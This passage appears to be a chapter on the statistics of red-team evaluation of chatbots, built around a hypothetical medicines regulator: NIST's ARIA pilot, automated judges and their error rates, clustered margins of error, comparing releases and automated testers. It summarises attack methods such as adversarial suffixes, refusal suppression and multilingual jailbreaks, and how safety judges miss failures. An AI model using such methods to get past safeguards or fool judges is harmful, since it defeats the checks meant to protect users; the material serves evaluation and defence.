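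The regulator can tell careless mistakes from differences in values by putting 100 transcripts back into each pharmacist's pile a few weeks later, without saying so. Careless pharmacists will contradict their earlier verdicts, while those with different values will repeat theirs. Careless mistakes also tend to be scattered, while differences in values recur in the same kind of conversation. Written reasons help too, as they did in the STAR study's arbitration, especially if the pharmacists write them before discussing the case. Otherwise a junior pharmacist may defer to a senior one.

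Under the ARIA plan, annotators who disagree try to reach consensus in a formal review. If they can't, NIST records both answers instead of taking a majority vote. This is sensible for disagreements about values. If both pharmacists call 60 refusals in 4,000 conversations unhelpful and only one objects to another 40, the regulator can report 1.5% on the narrow view and 2.5% on the broad one. An average of 2% would represent neither view. But if a disagreement comes from a slip, the regulator should correct the verdict. If it comes from an unclear rule, the regulator should redraft the rule and have the pharmacists judge all the affected conversations again.

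### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST piloted its approach in ARIA 0.1. Five organisations submitted seven chatbots, each for one or more of three scenarios, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025). In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to suggest food that suited the user's diet and allergies. In Pathfinder, it gave travel information, and the risk was that it would confidently make something up.

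NIST (2025) tested the applications in three ways. Model testing used fixed prompts, such as a request for Fourth of July hamburgers for someone with coeliac disease. In red-teaming, people tried to make the chatbot break the scenario's rules, for instance by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used the chatbot to plan a meal or a trip, or to learn about a series they hadn't finished.

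In *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), red-teamers reported how many of their attacks had worked, but trained assessors decided whether an application had broken its rules. An application broke its rules if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. For example, a meal planner would have broken them by suggesting peanuts to someone with a nut allergy or by refusing to suggest any recipe.

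Four annotators answered the question about broken rules, and NIST published two sets of totals:

| Did the application break its rules? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | None listed |
| Not answered because of an earlier answer | 223 | None listed |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

Among the yes and no answers, the share of yeses fell from 29% to 18% after calibration. In the design document, calibration means that annotators discuss difficult cases and resolve their differences by consensus, so the calibrated totals are probably agreed verdicts, while the earlier ones are individual answers. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily show that the annotators had wrongly reported more than a third of the violations.

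NIST annotated 508 conversations, so 964 answers is nearly two per conversation. Merging pairs of answers would cut the 630 yes and no answers to about 315 even if nobody changed their mind, which would explain much of the fall to 267. The change in the share of yeses could come from corrected mistakes, how annotators settled disagreements, or a different mix of conversations.

The way annotators settle split verdicts can greatly change the violation rate. Suppose two annotators judged each of 315 conversations, and both found a violation in 50 while only one did in another 85. If the annotators settled every split verdict as no violation, the rate would be 16%. If they settled every one as a violation, it would be 43%. The medicines regulator should therefore publish the number of split verdicts and how its pharmacists resolved them.

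Of the 741 answers to the question, 111 (15%) were "unable to determine". The share of yeses would be 40% if all of these were violations and 25% if none were. An annotator can't recognise a spoiler without knowing the plot, so NIST planned to provide reference material.

The 29% and 18% figures each combine seven applications, three scenarios and three kinds of test, as well as two opposite kinds of failure. Neither figure is therefore the failure rate of any one product.

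### Scores that can't rank the applications

NIST also combined the annotators' judgments with the testers' questionnaires into the Contextual Robustness Index, a risk score from 0 to 10 on which higher is worse. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain the calculation in *Branching Out*. They used answers from 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers, and annotations of 196 sessions. They averaged the answers to each question, then averaged those results across questions to get one score from annotators and one from testers, using medians for some of the field-testing results. Model testing had only annotators' scores. They then averaged the available scores for each of the three kinds of test, and the highest result became the application's overall score.

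For the Pathfinder application, annotators rated the red-teaming sessions 3.52 and the red-teamers rated them 2.24, for an average of 2.88. This average became the overall score because it was higher than the results of the other two tests.

| Kind of test | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
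| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns that comparing risk scores across applications isn't meaningful, because each application does a different task. This includes the comparison in which the meal planner appears to be more than twice as risky as the travel application. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores don't yet account for uncertainty.

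The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, for which NIST's script had eight prompts. Greenberg and colleagues note that its high scores rest on small samples. Taking the highest result stops a good performance in one test from hiding a bad one in another, but it lets a single unreliable result decide the overall score. If NIST had used the middle result instead, the TV application would have scored 3.55 and the meal planner 3.39, reversing their order.

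The index counts unnatural dialogue and superfluous information as well as broken rules, so readers can't tell from 6.30 what share of conversations failed. A developer can still use the individual scores to decide what to improve, but they are less useful to a regulator. The pilot plan describes ARIA as a research effort that is "not for reporting, oversight or certification purposes". NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind in September 2026.

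### Using models as judges

Five pharmacists can judge 5,000 conversations, but not the millions that automated testers could produce. Researchers therefore often leave the judging to software. The crudest kind searches for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts every other reply as a successful attack. Another kind, a classifier, is a model trained to label text as harmful or acceptable. A general-purpose language model can also act as judge, given instructions that may be a single line or a detailed rule. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that all of these judges are imperfect stand-ins for the rule for what counts as a failure.

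Wan and colleagues compared eight automated judges on identical replies. They gave 520 harmful requests to each of two Llama models, using two kinds of attack. One added a string of characters chosen to overcome refusals. The first author labelled all 1,040 replies to this attack by hand and counted 48 as successful attacks, meaning that the chatbot had failed.

A judge's detection rate is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable replies it flags wrongly. Taking the first author's labels as correct gives these rates for four of the judges:

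| Judge | Failures missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta | 3 | 20 | 94% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 4.5% |

Of the eight judges, GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no choice agreed best with the human labels (kappa 0.81). All eight gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but they split on 39 of the 48 real failures. High overall agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that they can recognise failures.

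The success rate also depends on the threshold. When GPT-4o scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. With another set of instructions and a scale from 0 to 10, moving the threshold hardly mattered because most scores were near 0 or 10.

These error rates depend on one person's labels, and some of the "errors" are differences between rules. For instance, OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for misinformation. The language models in the study are old, and newer ones may well judge better.

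But newer judges still differ. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the severity of failures in 2,904 records of AI coding sessions, and some were systematically harsher than others. The study didn't cover medicine, so a regulator would have to test its own judge on conversations about doses.

### How a judge creates a false difference

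A judge that makes the same mistakes with every chatbot may still rank them correctly. But a judge's error rates can differ between chatbots, because chatbots write differently and fail in different ways.

The first author checked the replies by hand and found successful attacks in 4.2% of Llama 2's and 5.0% of Llama 3's, a difference that chance could easily explain. The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look less than half as vulnerable. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 failures found by hand for Llama 3, but only 5 of the 22 for Llama 2. Fourteen of the 16 were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews.

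OpenAI Moderation gave the opposite impression, with 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. It flagged 34 of Llama 3's replies that the human labels didn't count as failures, and the search for refusal phrases identified 32 of those as refusals. Most of them were replies to requests about bombs or other weapons. The classifier assessed each reply without the request and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

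After Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant, but the HarmBench gap did not. A significance test can't detect a judge's errors, because it measures random variation and assumes that the judge is right.

Large differences are safer to rely on. The other attack altered the models internally to suppress refusals, and under every judge its success rate was between 58 and 91 percentage points higher than that of the added characters. A regulator comparing failure rates of 2% and 3% has much more reason to worry that the difference comes from the judge.

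### Correcting the failure rate

If the regulator knows a judge's error rates, it can correct for them. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share *d* of the failures and a share *f* of the acceptable conversations, so the flagged rate *q* is

*q* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives *q* − *f* = *p*(*d* − *f*), and therefore

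true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula works only if the judge is more likely to flag a failure than an acceptable conversation, since otherwise the flags contain no useful information.

Suppose a model judge reads the 5,000 medicines conversations and flags 100 of them, or 2%. If it detects 90% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the true rate is

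(0.02 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.005) = 0.0168,

or about 1.7%. That is about 84 failures. The judge has caught about 75 of them and missed about 8, and the other 25 or so flags are false alarms. About a quarter of the flags are therefore wrong, even though the judge wrongly flags only one acceptable conversation in 200.

When failures are rare, the estimated number of failures depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. With the same 100 flags, raising that rate from 0.5% to 1% lowers the estimate from 84 failures to 56, and raising it to 2% lowers the estimate to zero. The detection rate matters less here, since lowering it from 90% to 80% raises the estimate from 84 to 94.

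The regulator can estimate the false-alarm rate by having pharmacists judge a random sample of the same conversations without seeing the model's verdicts. The sample has to be large, because 1,000 acceptable conversations would produce only about five false alarms. The detection rate is harder to estimate, since a random sample of 500 conversations would contain only about eight failures.

One solution is to plant failures, as Apollo Research did in its coding sessions. The pharmacists could take 200 safe transcripts, write an unsafe dose into each, and count how many the judge flags. Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, so some should imitate real failures that testers found while exploring.

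The regulator also needs separate error rates for each chatbot or version it compares. In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier had a detection rate of 56% and a false-alarm rate of 0.6% across both models combined. Correcting each model's result with those shared rates gives 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3. This widens the gap from 2.5 percentage points to 4.5, even though, according to the human labels, Llama 3's rate is slightly higher than Llama 2's. The evasion conversations in the medicines test need their own error rates too, because a judge may overlook a dose in a scene from a novel.

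When failures are very rare, almost every flag is wrong. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a failure, a million conversations would contain 100. The same judge would catch 90 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so about 98% of its flags would be wrong. It could still save much work, because pharmacists could read the flagged conversations in about 204 hours, compared with 40,000 hours for the full million.

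## Calculating the failure rate and its margin of error

A model judge flagged 100 of the 5,000 medicines conversations, or 2%. If another 200 testers repeated the exercise on the same chatbot, the judge might flag 85 conversations or 120, just by chance. The regulator therefore needs a range as well as a rate. Most of the calculations here combine all 5,000 conversations to keep the arithmetic simple. The regulator would repeat the calculations separately for the 4,000 conversations in which testers played ordinary patients and the 1,000 in which they tried evasion.

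### The simple interval

The regulator can begin with the standard error formula used earlier for random samples. With *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 5,000, it gives

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 5,000) = 0.00198,

or about 0.2 percentage points. In large samples, about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The margin of error is therefore 1.96 × 0.198, or 0.39 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 2.4%. If the regulator repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

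In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends that developers publish the standard error and the number of questions with every test score. He notes that developers usually print the highest score in bold without necessarily checking whether chance could explain the lead.

The interval accounts only for chance, so it doesn't widen if the rule is badly written or the testers are unlike patients. It is also calculated as if the conversations were independent, meaning that knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. They aren't independent here, because 200 people produced all 5,000.

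### Why one tester's conversations resemble each other

A tester who writes in hurried fragments will probably do so in all 25 conversations. Another always lists every medicine in the first message, which makes the chatbot's task easier. If a tester's first ten conversations contain three failures, the next 15 will probably also have more failures than average.

The correlation *r* measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two conversations by the same tester are no more alike than two by different testers, and 1 if all of a tester's conversations have the same result. The design effect is the factor by which the resemblance inflates the variance, which is the square of the standard error. For *m* conversations per tester,

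design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

With *r* = 1, the design effect is *m*, so 25 conversations count as one. With *r* = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 5,000 conversations carry as much information as 5,000 / 3.4, or about 1,470, independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √3.4, or about 1.84, and the interval widens to about 1.3% to 2.7%.

The regulator doesn't have to guess *r* once the results are in. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which the regulator can calculate by hand:

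1. For each tester, subtract the expected number of flags (2% of 25, or 0.5) from the actual number, and square the result.
2. Add up the squares for all testers and take the square root.
3. Divide by the total number of conversations.

Suppose 160 testers had no flags, 20 had one and 20 had four. The squared differences from the mean of 0.5 flags per tester add up to 290, the square root is about 17, and the standard error is 0.34 percentage points instead of 0.20. That implies a design effect of about 3.0 and an *r* of about 0.08. The clustering is also visible without the formula, because about 80 testers would have at least one flag if conversations were independent, and only 40 do.

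Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on tests with related questions. The clustered standard error was 1.1 times the simple one on one reading test and 3.05 times on another. On a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, the ratio was 1.88, close to the 1.84 in the medicines example. Miller's clusters were groups of questions, and groups of conversations by one person may behave differently.

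The value of 0.1 for testers is an assumption. Ganguli and colleagues confirmed that testers differ, using a model that gave each one a separate baseline. Their public data include an anonymous number for each tester, so a regulator could use the data to estimate *r* before recruiting anyone. But those testers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, and *r* may be different when failures are rare.

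Unequal workloads make the problem worse. The *m* in the formula becomes the sum of the squared workloads divided by the total number of conversations. In Anthropic's exercise, where about 50 people made most of the attacks, *m* is nearly 500. If *r* were 0.1, the 38,961 attacks would give about as much precision as 770 independent ones. If each person had made 120 attacks, the figure would be about 3,000.

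In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts, and warn that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. Their 95% interval for one group of tasks is only 4.68% to 4.96%. With an average of 585 attempts per person, a correlation of 0.01 between attempts by the same person would make the correct margin of error about 2.6 times the one calculated by treating all attempts as independent.

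A high correlation between one person's ratings widens the margin of error less when each person gives only a few. In *AEGIS* (2026), a study of cyber-defence training, ratings of the exercise by the same person had correlations of 0.76 to 0.83. The design effect was still only about 2.6, so the 225 ratings were equivalent to about 87 independent ones. With 25 ratings per person, the design effect would have been about 20.

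### More testers or more conversations each

If *r* is 0.1, the regulator gains much more from additional testers than from additional conversations with the same ones:

| Testers | Conversations each | Total | Design effect | Equivalent independent conversations | 95% interval around 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25 | 5,000 | 3.4 | 1,470 | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 5.9 | 1,690 | 1.3% to 2.7% |
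| 400 | 25 | 10,000 | 3.4 | 2,940 | 1.5% to 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.4 | 3,570 | 1.5% to 2.5% |

A group of 200 testers can never provide more information than 200 / 0.1 = 2,000 independent conversations would, however many conversations they hold. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) describes a similar pattern in tests of what AI models prefer. Doubling the number of repeats was projected to raise the dependability of a result from 0.348 to 0.378 (where 1 is perfectly dependable), compared with 0.516 from doubling the number of different measuring instruments instead.

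But the regulator has to recruit and train every tester. If recruiting and training one tester costs as much as *c* conversations, the most economical workload is √( *c*(1 − *r*) / *r* ) conversations per tester. With *c* = 10 and *r* = 0.1, it is between nine and ten. For the price of 200 testers with 25 conversations each, the regulator could have 350 testers with ten each, equivalent to about 1,840 independent conversations instead of 1,470. Using 1,000 testers with five each would cost more than twice as much.

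Conversations can also cluster by scenario. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set, so his standard errors include the uncertainty from sampling them. The medicines regulator doesn't need to add that uncertainty because it has defined its target as the failure rate across 25 fixed scenarios. It would need to add it to make a claim about medication advice in general. With 200 conversations per scenario and a correlation of 0.05 within scenarios, the design effect would then be about 11, and only more scenarios could reduce the uncertainty much.

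### Adding the judge's uncertainty

The interval from 1.3% to 2.7% is for the share of conversations the judge flags. Correcting both ends for the judge's detection rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 0.5% gives a failure rate of about 0.9% to 2.5%, around an estimate of 1.7%. The corrected interval is right only if the regulator knows the judge's error rates exactly.

Suppose the regulator estimated the judge's false-alarm rate from 1,000 acceptable conversations, with five false alarms, and its detection rate from 200 planted failures, of which the judge caught 180. The regulator then works out how much the uncertainty in each rate moves the corrected rate. The flagged rate contributes a standard error of 0.41 percentage points, the false-alarm rate 0.25 and the detection rate 0.04. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.48 points, which widens the interval to about 0.7% to 2.6%.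 Nearly all the extra width comes from the false-alarm rate, so the regulator should spend its checking budget on measuring that rate more precisely.

Another method corrects for the judge's mistakes without estimating its two error rates separately. *QuEst* (Deng, Zollo et al., 2025) extends prediction-powered inference, which combines a few careful human labels with many machine labels. Suppose pharmacists read a random 1,000 of the 5,000 conversations and find 17 failures, while the judge flags 20 of the same 1,000. The judge's rate is 0.3 percentage points too high in that sample. It flagged 80 of the other 4,000, or 2%, so subtracting 0.3 points gives an estimated failure rate of 1.7%.

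The method also sets how much weight to give the model's labels. If they differ from the pharmacists' labels on seven of the 1,000 conversations, the best weight is about 0.6. The margin of error is then about 0.55 points, compared with 0.80 from the pharmacists' labels alone. Without the model, the pharmacists would have to read about 2,100 conversations to get the same margin. These margins don't include the design effect, which the regulator would still have to apply.

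### When testers find few failures or none

The simple formula breaks down when there are few failures. Each scenario in the medicines test has 80 plain conversations. If one of them contains a failure, the rate is 1.25% and the simple interval runs from −1.2% to 3.7%, although a rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that they fail with clustered questions too. It compares them with several alternatives, including the Wilson interval:

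( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96. For one failure in 80, it gives 0.2% to 6.7%. The regulator needs no design effect for testers here, because each tester attempts a scenario only once.

With no failures at all, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean that the regulator was certain the chatbot never fails. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean result very unlikely. Setting the chance of a clean result, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about

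3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 5,000 independent conversations were clean, the regulator could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.06%. With a design effect of 3.4, the limit would be about 0.2%. The regulator would have to take *r* from an earlier test, since a test without failures contains no information about how they cluster.

The same rule gives an upper limit of about 0.65% for the 458 clean prompts in Kaur's calculation, which favoured a rate of 0.5% over 1%.

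To show that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, the regulator would need about 300,000 independent conversations with no failures. At 11.6 minutes each, these would take human testers 58,000 hours. If each tester held 25 conversations and *r* were 0.1, the regulator would need just over a million conversations. If the judge missed one failure in ten, the regulator would need about 333,000 conversations even if they were all independent. For failures this rare, a regulator needs automated testers or a way to extrapolate from more common failures.

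### Comparing two releases

If the flagged rate falls from 2% to 1% after the developer releases a new version, the fall could be due to chance. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for these calculations, results from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

The standard error of a difference between two separate tests is √( SE₁² + SE₂² ), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates. With 5,000 conversations per release and a design effect of 3.4, these standard errors are 0.37 and 0.26 points, which gives 0.45 for the difference. The 95% interval for the fall in the failure rate is therefore about 0.1 to 1.9 points, which just excludes zero. The separate intervals for the two releases, 1.3% to 2.7% and 0.5% to 1.5%, overlap slightly, but this does not mean that nothing changed.

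But the regulator should decide how many conversations it needs before the test. Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power, and a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, the number of independent conversations per release is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / ( *p*₁ − *p*₂ )².

For a fall from 2% to 1%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 conversations per release. Multiplying by the design effect of 3.4 raises this to about 7,900, or 316 testers with 25 conversations each. With only 5,000 conversations, the power is about 61%, so the regulator would miss a real halving of the failure rate about two times in five.

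Using the same testers on both releases can reduce the number of conversations needed. A tester who is good at eliciting failures raises both failure rates, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference. If testers' underlying failure rates on the two releases have a correlation of 0.5, the regulator needs about 5,100 conversations per release instead of 7,900, so its 200 testers would be nearly enough.

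Miller recommends the same approach for questions, since those that are difficult for one model tend to be difficult for another. In his worked example, the scores have a correlation of 0.5, and he says that pairing reduces the variance by a third, but his own formula gives a reduction of half. He uses the wrong figure to conclude that a new test should contain at least 1,000 questions, when the correct figure gives about 730.

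Testers get better with practice, so if they all tested the old version first, the new one would look worse than it is. The regulator should have half of them start with each version, which requires the developer to keep the old one available. The regulator should also use the same instructions for both versions, because Feffer and colleagues found that wording affects results.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce the noise, unless the purpose is to study the model at that setting. At zero, the chatbot nearly always gives its most likely answer, so in the medicines test, a question that gets an unsafe answer one time in ten would probably never get one. The regulator would record no failures, but one in ten patients who asked that question would still get the unsafe answer.

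### Deciding when to stop

Suppose the regulator compares the releases after each 20% of the conversations and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the releases are equally safe, it will still report a difference about 14% of the time, because each of the five comparisons can produce a false positive. It can avoid this by fixing the number of conversations in advance and testing only at the end. If it needs the option of stopping early, it can require significance at about the 1.6% level in each comparison, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive near 5%.

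Stopping at a failure inflates the measured failure rate on average. Suppose the true rate is 2%, and each tester continues until the first failure, then reports one failure in however many conversations it took. Some testers would report one in 200 and others one in three, and the average reported rate would be about 8%.

Sometimes a tester will find an answer so dangerous that the developer has to know immediately. The protocol should allow the regulator to pass it on, and should state whether testing continues on the old version. If the developer insists on changing the chatbot at once, the regulator should report why the test ended early, since the resulting rate is likely to be too high.

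### Several kinds of failure at once

The medicines regulator will want to know which scenarios improved as well as whether the overall rate did. If it compares two equally safe releases in 25 scenarios, testing each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each scenario's result has to be significant at the 0.2% level. This nearly doubles the number of conversations needed per scenario for the same power. Holm's method, a refinement, applies the strictest threshold only to the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the others. Deng and colleagues point out that a simple Bonferroni correction is too conservative for estimating several related quantities, so they calculate a joint range instead.

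The regulator can also avoid much of the problem by naming its main failure rate in advance. In the study by Weidinger and colleagues, members of the group under attack did slightly worse than outsiders when only violations of the targeted rule counted, but better (41% against 35%) when any broken rule counted. Chance could explain both differences. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could have argued that either group did better.

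Eighty plain conversations per scenario are too few to estimate each scenario's failure rate precisely. Suppose the overall rate is 2%, but one scenario had six failures in 80, or 7.5%. The regulator could report 7.5%, which may be high largely by chance, or assume that every scenario has the same rate of 2%, which is probably false. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025), a study of young psychiatric patients with autism, calls these the unpooled and pooled approaches. It uses a compromise called partial pooling, which moves each patient's estimate towards the group's.

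In the medicines test, partial pooling works like adding imaginary conversations with the average failure rate to each scenario. If the scenarios' true rates typically vary by about 1.6 percentage points around 2%, the regulator adds about 80 conversations to each, including 1.6 failures. The estimate for the bad scenario becomes (6 + 1.6) / 160, or about 4.8%, and a scenario with no failures gets 1% instead of zero. If the scenarios differed more, the regulator would add fewer imaginary conversations, and each estimate would stay closer to that scenario's own data.

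Researchers already use partial pooling on AI data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that compared novices helped by an AI model with novices who had only the internet. Its statistical model shared information across five laboratory tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies the method to 29,923 results from 54 models, where many combinations of model and task had few observations. A similar statistical model could jointly estimate the differences between the medicines scenarios and between the testers, so the regulator wouldn't need a separate design effect.

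However, partial pooling can hide a real danger. If the scenario with six failures is the only one with a dose in teaspoons, the other 24 provide little evidence about its failure rate, and there is no good reason to lower its estimated rate to 4.8%. The regulator should publish the raw count of six in 80 next to the pooled estimate, and run more conversations with doses in teaspoons.

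## Using automated tests to reach rare failures

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 conversations, which would take the medicines regulator's human testers 58,000 hours. A language model can hold the same conversations in 25 hours if each takes a minute and 200 run at once, but they may not be equally good evidence about patients. For even rarer failures, automated tests also become too slow, and the regulator has to estimate the frequency of failures that no test has produced.

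### How a model plays the tester

An automated tester is usually a second language model. In the medicines test, the regulator gives this model the same instructions it gives human testers. The model writes an opening message, a program sends it to the chatbot and returns the reply, and the model writes the next message. The exchange stops when the model has an answer or has sent ten messages. The program saves the transcript, and a judge decides whether it contains a failure.

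Some tools accept new goals in ordinary language. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a small model that can write attacks for goals it wasn't trained on, so a regulator could look for a new kind of failure without building a new tool. But the researchers attacked only three models, worked mainly in English, and used software to judge the results, partly because judging unfamiliar harms would have required specialists.

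Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, list the usual arguments for automation: it saves time and money, spares people from distressing material, and works at a scale people can't match. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) adds that automated tests can run continuously.

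For a regulator, the greatest benefit of automated tests may be that they can be repeated exactly. If the developer updates the chatbot every month, reassembling 200 people each time is impractical, and they would get better with practice. A program can run the same 25 scenarios on the night of the update. The regulator has to keep the automated tester's version fixed, because a more capable tester could raise the failure rate of an unchanged chatbot.

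The volume is less valuable than it looks, because an automated tester is in effect one tester. If its conversations resemble one another as much as one person's do, with the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, even a million of them tell us only as much about testers in general as roughly 10 independent conversations (1 / 0.1) would. They do measure very precisely how the chatbot behaves with that one program. The regulator can give the program 200 different patient profiles, but this helps only if the profiles change how it writes.

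### What automated testers miss

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that automated attackers find more vulnerabilities than people do on standard tests. But every such test starts from a fixed list of harms, and searching that list more thoroughly won't reveal a harm that is missing from it. In the medicines case, the list might omit a remedy that one immigrant community buys under a foreign brand name. A tester from that community might well mention it without prompting.

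Gaikwad tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B with 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An automated judge labeled none of the English replies unsafe, but labeled 35 of the 375 replies (9.3%) in the other languages unsafe. No native speakers checked the labels, so errors by the translator or the judge may explain some of the 35. Gaikwad's significance test also treats the 375 replies as independent, although they answer the same 75 requests in five languages.

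Once someone had thought of adding the languages, software ran the experiment in about two hours on a laptop. This supports using people to extend the list and programs to search it, as Gaikwad also recommends.

Gaikwad argues that incident databases under-report the same harms that English-language tests miss, because the databases rely mostly on English-language news. Developers therefore may not learn about these harms from incidents after release, which seems a good reason for a regulator not to wait for complaints. However, the experiment doesn't measure how much local testers would add, because none took part.

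*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares how often AI agents completed tasks for simulated users and for real people in the United States. On the hardest tasks, the agents never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderate tasks, they succeeded about 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with people. The study didn't involve red-teaming, but it shows that tests with simulated users can underestimate an agent's success on some tasks and overestimate it on others.

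Zhang and colleagues also worry that automated testing loses context. They cite content moderation, where automated filters removed harmless pictures of breastfeeding and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. Their essay argues from analogy and doesn't measure what automated red-teaming misses. Like *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), it favours programs that support human testers over those that replace them.

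### Calibrating automated tests with a smaller human test

The medicines regulator can measure how programs differ from people by giving both the same task. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, pairs each human participant with a simulated user with the same profile. In one version, the simulated user reads the person's conversations and ranks the chatbots. In the other, it holds its own conversations with the chatbots before ranking them. The regulator needs the second comparison, because a program may rank transcripts as a patient would without writing like one.

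The results are then used to correct the automated failure rate, an approach that *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls statistical calibration. It works like the correction for a model judge. Suppose software turns the 25 scenarios into 2,000 versions by changing the products, the symptoms and the patient's age. The automated tester attempts all 2,000, and people attempt a random 200 of them. The automated failure rate is 3.0% on all 2,000 and 3.2% on the shared 200, where people's rate is 2.4%. The automated rate is therefore 0.8 points too high on the shared versions, so the estimate for people on all 2,000 is 3.0 − 0.8 = 2.2%.

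How much this helps depends on whether people and the program find failures in the same versions. If their results on the shared versions correlate at 0.7, the best weighting makes the margin of error about a quarter smaller than with the human results alone. At a correlation of 0.3, it is only about 4% smaller. When failures are rare, the correlation will probably be low, because most versions produce no failures for either.

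The correction is unreliable if the shared versions aren't a random selection, or if the regulator applies it to a language that no human testers used. *Lost in Simulation* also suggests that easy and hard scenarios need separate corrections. A new release of the chatbot may change the gap between human and automated test results, so the regulator should repeat a small human test after major updates.

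Calibration also requires failures to compare. If a dangerous reply occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 5,000 human conversations has about a 95% chance of containing none.

### Predicting the effect of more attempts

The method of Feng and colleagues, described earlier, uses a beta distribution to predict how many requests would fail if testers repeated them more often. Under that distribution, the chance of *k* failures in *n* attempts at one request is

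C(*n*, *k*) × B(*k* + α, *n* − *k* + β) / B(α, β),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, B is a standard function called the beta function, and α and β set the shape of the distribution. This is the Beta-Binomial model. A computer finds the α and β that best fit the counts for all the requests together.

In the Beta-Binomial model with α = 0.4 and β = 4, about 60% of requests with no failures in 100 attempts would fail at least once in the next 900. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed failure rate as its true rate, predicts that these requests will never fail.

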